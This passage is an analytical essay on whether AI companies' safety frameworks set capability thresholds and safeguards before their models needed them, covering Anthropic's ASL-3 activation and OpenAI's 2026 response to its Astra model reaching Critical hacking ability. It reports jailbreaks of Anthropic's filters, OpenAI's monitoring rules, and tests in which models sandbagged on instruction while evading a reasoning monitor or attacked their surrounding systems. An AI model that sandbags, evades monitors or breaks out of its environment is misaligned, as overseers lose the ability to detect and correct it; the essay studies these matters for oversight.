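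The two camps also apply different standards. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible per unit of "business pain", so partial improvements count as success. Critics such as Collman and colleagues ask whether the frameworks are adequate to the danger. Christiano's estimate shows how a framework could do well by the first standard and badly by the second. He wrote that even a tenfold cut would leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling companies responsible if they caused a 1% risk of extinction.

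If the strong defence is right, we should see the kind of long, expensive pause that would refute the moderate sceptics. We should also see companies keep their most demanding commitments as their models approach the relevant thresholds.

If the weak defence is right, the evidence should be less dramatic. Companies should hire staff and build safeguards before they reach a threshold, accept short delays to finish those safeguards, and publish more about their tests. They should also protect better against dangers that their frameworks name than against similar dangers that the frameworks leave out. If the strong sceptical view is right and frameworks never change decisions, naming a danger should make no difference. This comparison is imperfect, because companies are likely to name the dangers that already worry them most.

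### Whether a deadline needs a promise

If frameworks work mainly by giving staff a deadline, a company may not need to promise anything. It could name a threshold, set a target date for the safeguards and tell its managers to meet it. On this view, Anthropic would not lose much by dropping its promise to pause.

Karnofsky largely agrees. He thinks most of the old policy's force inside Anthropic came from everyone knowing that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it. Version 3.0 relies on the same pressure. It requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined.

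Karnofsky expects achievable goals to motivate people better than remote ones. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his personal record than when trying to beat the world record. The experience with ASL-4 supports his view, because staff worked towards it with less urgency than they had shown for ASL-3, even though the promise to pause was still in force.

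But the success with ASL-3 does not show that a goal is enough by itself, because Anthropic built those safeguards while it was still promising to pause. Staff had a reachable goal, and missing it could have blocked a launch. Karnofsky admits that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than the possibility of having to stop training new models. He thinks more specific and realistic goals may compensate for this, but calls it an open question.

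A promise also gives people outside the company grounds to accuse it of breaking its word. If Anthropic misses a nonbinding goal, they can only complain about poor progress. Similarly, Williams and Freund think that if a risk report required by version 3.0 described the risk as unacceptably high but still justified a release, it would not provoke the reaction that breaking the promise to pause would have.

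The Roadmap offers a partial test of this disagreement. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening the goals simply because it cannot carry them out. If it meets difficult goals on time, even when they compete with product launches, the promise to pause probably added little to the pressure of a deadline. If it keeps postponing or weakening them, the promise was probably part of what made the company act.

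## Which parts were written before the capabilities they cover

Anthropic and OpenAI have each put stronger safeguards on a model because they could not rule out that it had reached one of their capability thresholds. Google DeepMind has reported models that set off its early alerts. In each case, the company had published some version of the threshold more than a year earlier, but it rewrote or filled in the safeguards during the ten months before it first had to act on them.

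| Threshold | Threshold written | Safeguard standard written | Company acted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 19 September 2023; reworded 15 October 2024 | 19 September 2023; rewritten 15 October 2024 | 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 20 months from the first texts, 7 from the rewritten ones |
| OpenAI, High, for biology and chemistry | 18 December 2023; reworded 15 April 2025 | Limit on the risk score, 18 December 2023; safeguard guidelines, 15 April 2025 | July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 19 months from the first texts, 3 from the new ones |
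| OpenAI, High, for cybersecurity | 18 December 2023; reworded 15 April 2025 | Limit on the risk score, 18 December 2023; safeguard guidelines, 15 April 2025 | February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | Almost 26 months from the first texts, almost 10 from the new ones |
| Google DeepMind, first level for help with weapons of mass destruction | May 2024; reworded February 2025 | Recommended security level, February 2025 | August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (an alert only) | 15 months from the first threshold, 6 from the security level |

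The table can include only thresholds that a company wrote. If a model acquires a dangerous ability that its developer's framework never covered, the table has no row for it. The table therefore shows whether companies wrote these thresholds in time, but not whether they missed other dangers.

### How ASL-3 changed before Anthropic used it

In September 2023, Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its best model, at ASL-2. It judged that Claude 2 and similar models sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much danger. It also warned that the next generation of models might need ASL-3 safeguards. So when Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 threshold, it had seen early signs of the capability but did not believe any model had it yet. It expected its main ASL-3 commitments to become relevant "in the next year or two", and they did 20 months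 later.

Anthropic removed two parts of the threshold in the meantime. The first version covered self-replication, which the company would test with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. One task was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that stole customers' access keys, and another was to write a worm that spread across a small network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would have triggered ASL-3. In version 2, of October 2024, Anthropic made this level of ability a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation, explaining that it no longer thought it called for ASL-3.

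The other part covered hacking. In 2023, Anthropic said that before it released an ASL-3 model, experts would have to try to get the model to help with cyberattacks or weapons. A year later, while its models were improving, Version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped this standard for hacking and put cyberattacks on a list of abilities to investigate, with no threshold or required safeguards.

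The weapons threshold became more precise. Under version 2, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic compares what such people could do with full access to the model and what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year.

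This threshold dates from October 2024, not 2023, but it still came before the first warning. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did somewhat better than earlier models on tests related to biological weapons but was still well below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some outside testers said it performed unlike any model they had tested.

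The safeguard standard also changed. In 2023, Anthropic required leading experts to attack the safeguards and fail, and promised security that even states could defeat only at significant expense. In 2024, it required that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to extract seriously dangerous help consistently, without setting a number of hours or a pass mark. It also said its security did not have to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, it excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers its security had to stop.

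Anthropic decided how to interpret the release standard only when it activated the standard. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adopts a "largely qualitative" reading, which requires the company to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make such weapons and to put significant obstacles in their way. The company acknowledged that stricter readings were possible but thought they would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits.

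The choice of reading could have mattered. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of Anthropic's filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them answered all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Under the 2023 wording, which called for "many dozens of hours" of expert attack without serious success, a similar result on the released model might have counted as a failure. But the challenge used different filters from those on Claude Opus 4, so its results don't show that Claude Opus 4 would have failed.

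The plans that Anthropic published alongside version 2 are better evidence of foresight. For release, it planned controls on who could use a less restricted model, real-time filters, slower monitoring of conversations, and quick repairs after a jailbreak. All of these were part of the ASL-3 safeguards seven months later. The plans were non-binding, and the security plans partly recorded existing practice because many of the measures were already in place. But Anthropic was still building the release safeguards when it described their design, before the first warning came, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

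### What activation required and what it cost

Anthropic announced the activation on 22 May 2025, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). The company had added more than 100 security controls. Access to the model's weights now requires a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and it expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software.

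The most experimental control was the limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It slows a thief down, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and said it expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult.

The main safeguard on use was a set of language models that act as filters. Anthropic divided possible conversations into prohibited ones, permissible ones related to the danger, and clearly harmless ones. It generated artificial examples of each and trained the filters to block only the prohibited kind. At first the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 to people who reported jailbreaks that worked across many questions.

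The safeguards wrongly blocked some users' requests. Anthropic expected these to affect a narrow range of traffic but did not say how many there were. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption, which involved checks on their identity, security and record of following the rules. Customers could also use Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time as Claude Opus 4 but with the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

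The safeguards required extra computing power and staff. Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate" and gave no figure. In Version 2, it had estimated that ASL-3 security would need 5–10% of employees, and at activation 5.2% worked in security or related roles, just within that range. Anthropic did not report that the safeguards had delayed the launch.

### Activation as a precaution

Neither company had established that these models could do what the thresholds describe. Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards and might remove them if the model didn't need them. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It also described its treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as a precaution.

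Anthropic's policy required this kind of precaution. Under version 2, the company must show that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold or else "act as though the model has surpassed" it, so the requirement applied once Anthropic concluded that it could not rule the danger out. Even before that, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not the tests showed a need. It wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and to start finding their faults.

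OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires less. It says the company will begin work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding, but it does not require OpenAI to treat a model as High when the evidence is still unclear at launch. The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and may ask for deeper tests. OpenAI's two precautionary decisions therefore reflect its judgement at the time more than the framework's requirements.

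Defenders can reasonably call this caution ahead of proof. Laboratory tests of whether a model helps novices take months, and a company that waited for the results would be selling the model without safeguards in the meantime. The safeguards may prevent a great many deaths if the alarm is real, whereas a false alarm means the company has used some computing power and inconvenienced some biologists.

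Sceptics can reply that the tests are too weak to settle the question, so the company acts when its staff lose confidence rather than when a model reaches the threshold. That confidence depends on tests the staff designed themselves. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that such evaluations are "inherently challenging" and that it takes longer to determine a model's status as it nears a threshold. A company whose testers are easily satisfied could keep clearing its models for another year.

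Anthropic's handling of another threshold supports the sceptics' worry. In October 2024, the company added a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026, it said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Similar doubts about the weapons threshold had led it to activate the safeguards.

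Finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the research threshold would have changed less than it seems. A model that reaches it needs ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already built, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. To avoid relying only on its subjective assessments, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which covers some of what that written case would. Still, Anthropic had cleared the model on a judgement that outsiders could not easily check.

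Both readings are partly right, because weak tests explain why the companies were in doubt and a rule like Anthropic's determines what they must do about it. But precautionary activation makes it harder to establish whether the safeguards came before the capability. It shows that the safeguards were in place on the first model the company could not clear. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had the capability and the tests missed it, the safeguards came one model too late.

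### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI had a High level for both biology and cybersecurity in December 2023, but the standard then was only a limit on a model's risk score after safeguards. The April 2025 version describes the abilities and safeguards in more detail. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is High in cybersecurity if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities, without human help.

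Both kinds of model need stronger security, and OpenAI must protect them against misuse before releasing them. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. OpenAI's stated reason is that such a model might get around the technical measures used to contain and monitor it.

In April 2025, OpenAI said that none of its models could yet pose severe risks in biology or hacking, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. Three months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Because the gap was so short, OpenAI could have written the new standard knowing roughly what its next models could do and which safeguards it could have ready. This explanation fits hacking less well, because GPT-5.3-Codex appeared almost ten months after the standard.

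Even the 2025 version leaves OpenAI much to decide at launch. The company calls the safeguards in the appendix illustrative and warns against treating them as a definitive checklist. For each release, it works out how the harm could happen, chooses safeguards against it and decides how well they must work, so it sets that standard when the model is already awaiting release.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines the next capability level, Critical, but specifies no safeguards for it. It says that OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified some.

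### Google DeepMind's alerts and late additions

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets alerts below them to give warning before a model reaches one. The first version of its framework, in May 2024, had levels for biology, hacking, autonomy and AI research. In February 2025, the company widened the biology level to cover other weapons of mass destruction and recommended a level of security for each threshold. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the hacking alert, and in August Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for weapons of mass destruction. The alerts alone don't show that either model reached a threshold.

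In September 2025, 16 months after the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company added this level later than those for other dangers, in response to concerns about persuasive chatbots that people had held for years. But it had not reported any model with manipulative abilities that strong, so it probably still wrote the level before the capability arrived.

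Other companies made different choices about the same danger. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 framework but removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that usage rules and work with legislators would deal with it better. Anthropic said in both 2024 and 2025 that it did not understand highly persuasive AI well enough to make commitments about it. Since the companies' models had broadly similar abilities, their decisions seem to have depended more on what each company thought a framework was for than on what its models could do.

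### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. The most specific version of the promise was that the company would define the ASL-4 capabilities and develop tests for their warning signs before it continued training any model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. This was meant to ensure that Anthropic always had rules for the next model as well as the current one.

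It is less clear whether Anthropic also promised to describe the ASL-4 safeguards. The detailed commitments cover only capabilities and tests. But in a footnote, the company says it uses "ASL" mainly to mean a set of safety measures, so a reader could reasonably have expected "defining ASL-4" to include them.

Version 2 replaced this promise with a weaker one, moving the deadline from training to deployment. Anthropic said it was working on the ASL-4 thresholds and would check any ASL-3 model against them before deploying it. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The list of changes at the end of version 2 explains the decision about tests but does not mention the promise about ASL-4.

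On 31 March 2025, 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published two thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards: the ability to give substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and the ability to speed up AI development dramatically. For the second, Anthropic said ASL-4 security would have to protect against theft by states. It left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards for weapons to "a future update", but the only new version before the complete rewrite of February 2026 changed a footnote about insiders.

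The journalist Lovely raised the matter on launch day in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the policy still lacked the promised warning-sign tests. He also found that the company's main version history did not flag the change, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

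One reader of his article wondered whether the promise was technically intact, since Anthropic had not confirmed that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. That defence is weak, because the 2023 deadline depended on warning signs, not confirmation. Anthropic has a better defence on the merits. If its tests go out of date within months, ASL-4 tests written in 2023 or 2024 might have been useless by the time anyone needed them. But that is a reason to change the promise openly, and it does not explain why the list of changes omitted this one.

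Anthropic kept part of its 2023 promise. It defined the ASL-4 capabilities before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, though perhaps not before it trained the model, since the training data ran to March 2025. It did not publish the warning-sign tests. Anthropic had replaced the 2023 promise by then, so it did not break the policy in force, but anyone who relied on the 2023 text got less than they were promised.

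### How often the text came first

In all four cases in the table, the company wrote its threshold before the capability arrived, contrary to what the sceptics claim. This remains true if we count from the latest substantial rewording of each threshold, although OpenAI's biology threshold then came only three months before the capability.

A general description of the required protection also came first in all four cases, but a standard stating what result would count as a pass came first in none of the three activations. Anthropic's 2023 standard came closest, because it required experts to try for dozens of hours and fail, but the company replaced it before any model had to meet it.

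The cases outside the table are less favourable to the companies. Anthropic wrote a self-replication threshold and a hacking standard in advance, then withdrew both. It also activated ASL-3 before it had described the ASL-4 safeguards for weapons. The companies mostly foresaw which abilities would be dangerous, but did not set the exact requirements until they knew much more about the models that would have to meet them.

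## What OpenAI did when a model reached its highest threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next flagship model, Astra, might have reached Critical in hacking ability, a level for which the company's April 2025 framework specified no safeguards. OpenAI had said in advance what it would do at this point and published dated accounts of what it then did, so outsiders can compare the two. Nearly all the evidence about what happened inside the company comes from those accounts.

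### What OpenAI had said it would do

A model can reach the Critical threshold for hacking in either of two ways. Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected systems. Or, given only a general goal, it can devise a new way of attacking a well-protected target and carry out the attack from start to finish. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

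If a model had this ability, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The same clause applies to biology and to AI that speeds up its own improvement.

OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The update would supply the missing standard, so the company would have to halt only if the update came late. But OpenAI worded only the halt as a duty and did not promise the update.

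Another passage is stricter than the halt clause, which OpenAI could satisfy by writing a standard. Under this passage, OpenAI must have additional safeguards working during the development of any model that has reached Critical, or that it forecasts will reach Critical, even if it never plans to release the model.

At least some outside readers took the Critical level to mean that training must stop. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a 2025 commentary, summarized it as "do not train further, ideally roll back to previous checkpoint". The 2025 clause also lacks the 2023 exemption for safety work, but OpenAI did not define "development".

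### From the first warning to the release

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
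| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and its largest planned training run was on hold; announced that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with limits on its use for hacking |
| October | Released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model that it also rated Critical |

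A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay releasing its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

OpenAI was already tightening its security for another reason. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had then paused some training for two weeks. But it attributed several later measures to the finding about Astra. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and its strictest security for all Astra work, because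 the model might be Critical.

OpenAI released the model with restrictions. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks such as writing a demonstration exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, and at first only a group of testers could use the model for such work. OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

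### The evidence that Astra was Critical

In ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's tests, a model must turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled.

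OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The company's experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

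These results show a dangerous ability, but OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra met the definition, which requires exploits of every severity in "many" critical systems. OpenAI could have tried to avoid its own halt clause by arguing that success against one browser and one operating system did not amount to "many". Instead, it concluded that Astra met the definition. This counts against the sceptics' prediction that a company will find its model below the threshold when reaching it would be inconvenient, although OpenAI made the finding official only two days before the release.

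### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI paused only part of Astra's development. On 18 August, it reported that some training and evaluation of Astra already met the new requirements, while "a significant number" of workloads remained paused. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published with the designation on 1 September, the company wrote that it had "delayed parts of" the model's development and release.

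The large run that OpenAI held until 28 August used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. The run seems to have been meant for future versions of Astra. If so, the hold delayed those versions more than Astra itself. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

OpenAI could defend this partial pause by arguing that the halt clause did not apply in August, because it had not yet found that Astra was Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that the assessment was preliminary and that the company had not classified the model. But if the clause applies only after an official finding, a company can keep developing a model for as long as it puts off that finding. On this reading, the clause did not stop any development, because OpenAI restarted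 its large run four days before the designation.

A better defence is that the clause requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. If the company had specified them by 7 August, it could continue any work that met them and pause the rest, which is roughly what it did. The announcement that day referred to strengthened security requirements, so OpenAI had written at least some of the safeguards.

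However, later posts suggest they were incomplete. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had defined and started to implement stronger requirements over the preceding weeks. It later said it had held the larger runs while it "established higher bars for the safety and security of their training environment". So OpenAI was probably still deciding what its largest runs would need while smaller work on Astra continued.

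A complete halt could also have prevented OpenAI from making Astra safer, because some safeguards, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, come from training. The company said it used its smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards, and it moved safety work to the more secure systems first. In effect, it allowed itself something like the exemption for safety work that it had dropped from the framework in 2025. That was sensible, although Collman and colleagues had called the 2023 rule toothless partly because of that exemption.

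In one respect, OpenAI did more than the halt clause required. It kept workloads paused until they met the new security requirements, whereas the clause would have let it resume once it had written a standard. This fits the other passage, which requires working safeguards during development. Someone who read only the halt clause in 2025 would have expected a complete stop until OpenAI had written a standard. Instead, OpenAI gradually brought its workloads under the new security requirements while some of them kept running.

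### Whether OpenAI specified a Critical standard

OpenAI wrote new requirements and published some of them. Code written by a model must run in stronger isolation from other systems, and breaking into one part of the research network should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also required new models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, before staff could use them widely to write code.

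The monitoring rules are the most specific. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the model may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI followed this rule if they had access to its logs.

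On 1 September, OpenAI described what safeguards must achieve for any model with hacking ability like Astra's. The safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking well-protected targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. This looks like an outline of a Critical standard, and OpenAI may have had a fuller version internally.

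But the outline leaves open how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to make it break its rules and help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say in that post what percentage the model had to reach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the blog ailabwatch, had already criticized the text for giving no "level of assurance" for most safeguards, and said that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

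A required level would have been useful because Astra's results were mixed. OpenAI set up a test in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and warn that finding no failures in it does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

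Astra was also better at hiding what it was doing. Testers told it to do badly on purpose in a quiz about dangerous knowledge without being detected. A monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly tried to underperform on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing it as an agent.

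OpenAI had reasons to release the model anyway. Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules of its own accord. In the test with the tempting systems, a monitor that saw both the model's actions and its reasoning caught every attack testers told the model to make. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also described alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

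Those arguments might justify the release, but OpenAI's announcements did not say how much harder a Critical model could become to monitor before the company would have to withhold it. If OpenAI had published such a limit in July, outsiders could have seen whether Astra stayed within it. The system card came out on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted, so nobody outside the company could use it to check the decision to resume.

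### Whether the framework came first

OpenAI did not update its framework before Astra reached Critical. On 18 August, it wrote that it would "evolve" the framework and that it needed an approach that went beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. Two weeks later, the link to the framework in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still led to the April 2025 update.

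OpenAI had earlier chances to write the missing standard. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, six months before the warning about Astra. It had also promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary, so a review was due by April 2026.

On 28 May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document therefore did not replace the Preparedness Framework, whose existing text was still in force ten weeks later when OpenAI faced a possible Critical model.

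OpenAI had not finished a new version of the framework by October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* reported that the threshold for Terra came from the April 2025 version. Terra operates desktop software for office tasks and costs a tenth as much as Astra for the same amount of text. OpenAI released it with the protections it had built for Astra. Those protections seem to have become the Critical standard for hacking in practice, although OpenAI had not added them to the framework.

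OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, sets out more of what a revised framework might contain. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and says that frontier training should take place without live internet access. The company was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI presented all this as an account of its current practices, not as a new version of the framework. No new version appears to have come out by 4 December, more than three months after OpenAI announced it would write one.

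OpenAI could reasonably argue that an earlier update would have been less useful. Before July, it had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The break-in at Hugging Face also convinced it that isolation alone could not contain its strongest models. A Critical standard written in the spring would probably have contained the same mistakes.

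Even a flawed standard would have given outsiders something to check, and OpenAI could have corrected it after the break-in. The company published detailed new requirements within 11 days of announcing that Astra might be Critical, so the subject was clear enough to write about. OpenAI did not break a firm promise, because it had said only that it expected to update the framework. But the expected update was the main reason readers could accept a framework with nothing written for its most dangerous level.

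At the end of November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. OpenAI had likewise expected to have safeguards in place before a model reached Critical.

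### A delay caused by an old threshold and a new standard

Defenders of frameworks can point out that OpenAI first described a Critical level in December 2023, when its models were far from reaching it. Almost three years later, a model came close enough for the company to pause some of its work and postpone the release of a flagship product. OpenAI itself says it wrote the framework to plan for such abilities before they emerged.

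The safeguards were also a burden on OpenAI. It said its new security standards came with "great cost and delays to frontier research", though some of this came from the response to the break-in. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses, and OpenAI extended it to Astra's customers. By announcing on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, before the safeguards were ready, OpenAI made it harder to release the model without them. A company that cared only about appearances could have delayed the announcement until they were ready.

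Sceptics can point out that OpenAI wrote the safeguards after the model existed, when it knew what Astra could do and how soon it might be ready to sell. OpenAI also judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. It had published no earlier Critical standard for comparison, so outsiders would not have noticed if it had made this one stricter or looser.

The delay was also short. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, so the finding delayed the release by at most 27 days. OpenAI had not announced a release date, and the actual delay may have been shorter.

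Both accounts are largely right. OpenAI wrote the threshold long before needing it, but wrote the standard when it already had a model waiting for release. If the threshold caused even a week of the delay, the strong sceptical view that frameworks never change a company's decisions is false. The moderate view could still be right, because on that view a company would accept a delay of about a few weeks. The case would have been a much harder test if the safeguards had needed another six months.

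The framework also specifies no safeguards for Critical in biology. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional warning marks on all four tests for that level. It came closest on a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. If a later model reaches Critical in biology, the protections OpenAI built to stop hacking will cover only part of the problem, and the company may again have to write a standard while it holds the model back.

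## Whether the texts are exact enough to be kept or broken

A promise constrains a company only if some conduct would clearly break it, and many promises in the frameworks are too vague for that. OpenAI, for example, promised to halt the development of Critical models but never defined "development", so readers can still disagree about whether it kept that promise in August 2026.

### What makes a commitment checkable

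An outsider can check a commitment that has a measurable trigger, a stated action, a deadline and a judge who does not work for the company. Suppose a company promises only to improve its security if its models become much more dangerous. It can deny that they have, because it never said how it would measure the danger. It can make a minor change and call that an improvement, or say for two years that the work is under way. Even if the company had specified the measure, the action and the deadline in advance, it might still be the only one to see the test results.

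Real frameworks have the same weaknesses. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind says its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" after a release, so it could leave them unchanged and still keep its word. OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments", but it doesn't define "major" or set a date. It could publish a system card three months after a launch, or decide that a launch was too minor to need one, without breaking this clause.

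Some companies have been more exact on individual points. Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months, and G42 promised a yearly outside audit of whether it was following its framework.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also contains a clause that later caused a public dispute. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The table compares the clause with a version that an outsider could check, using example numbers.

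| | OpenAI's clause | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model is High in cybersecurity, which OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment" | The model reaches OpenAI's pass marks on all three of its hacking tests, however long it can work alone |
| Action | Have safeguards that meet the High standard, for which OpenAI gives only illustrations | Limit the model to 50 employees until monitors have caught at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage staged by testers |
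| Deadline | By the time internal use is "large-scale", which OpenAI does not define | Before a 51st employee gets access, with the results published within 14 days |
| Judge | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | An outside testing organisation that OpenAI cannot dismiss for its findings |

Under the checkable version, OpenAI would break its promise by giving a 51st employee access too early, and anyone with the access records could prove it. The rule might still be a bad one, because the staged sabotage might be too easy to catch or 50 employees might be too many. But critics could argue about those faults before a model triggered the rule.

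### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

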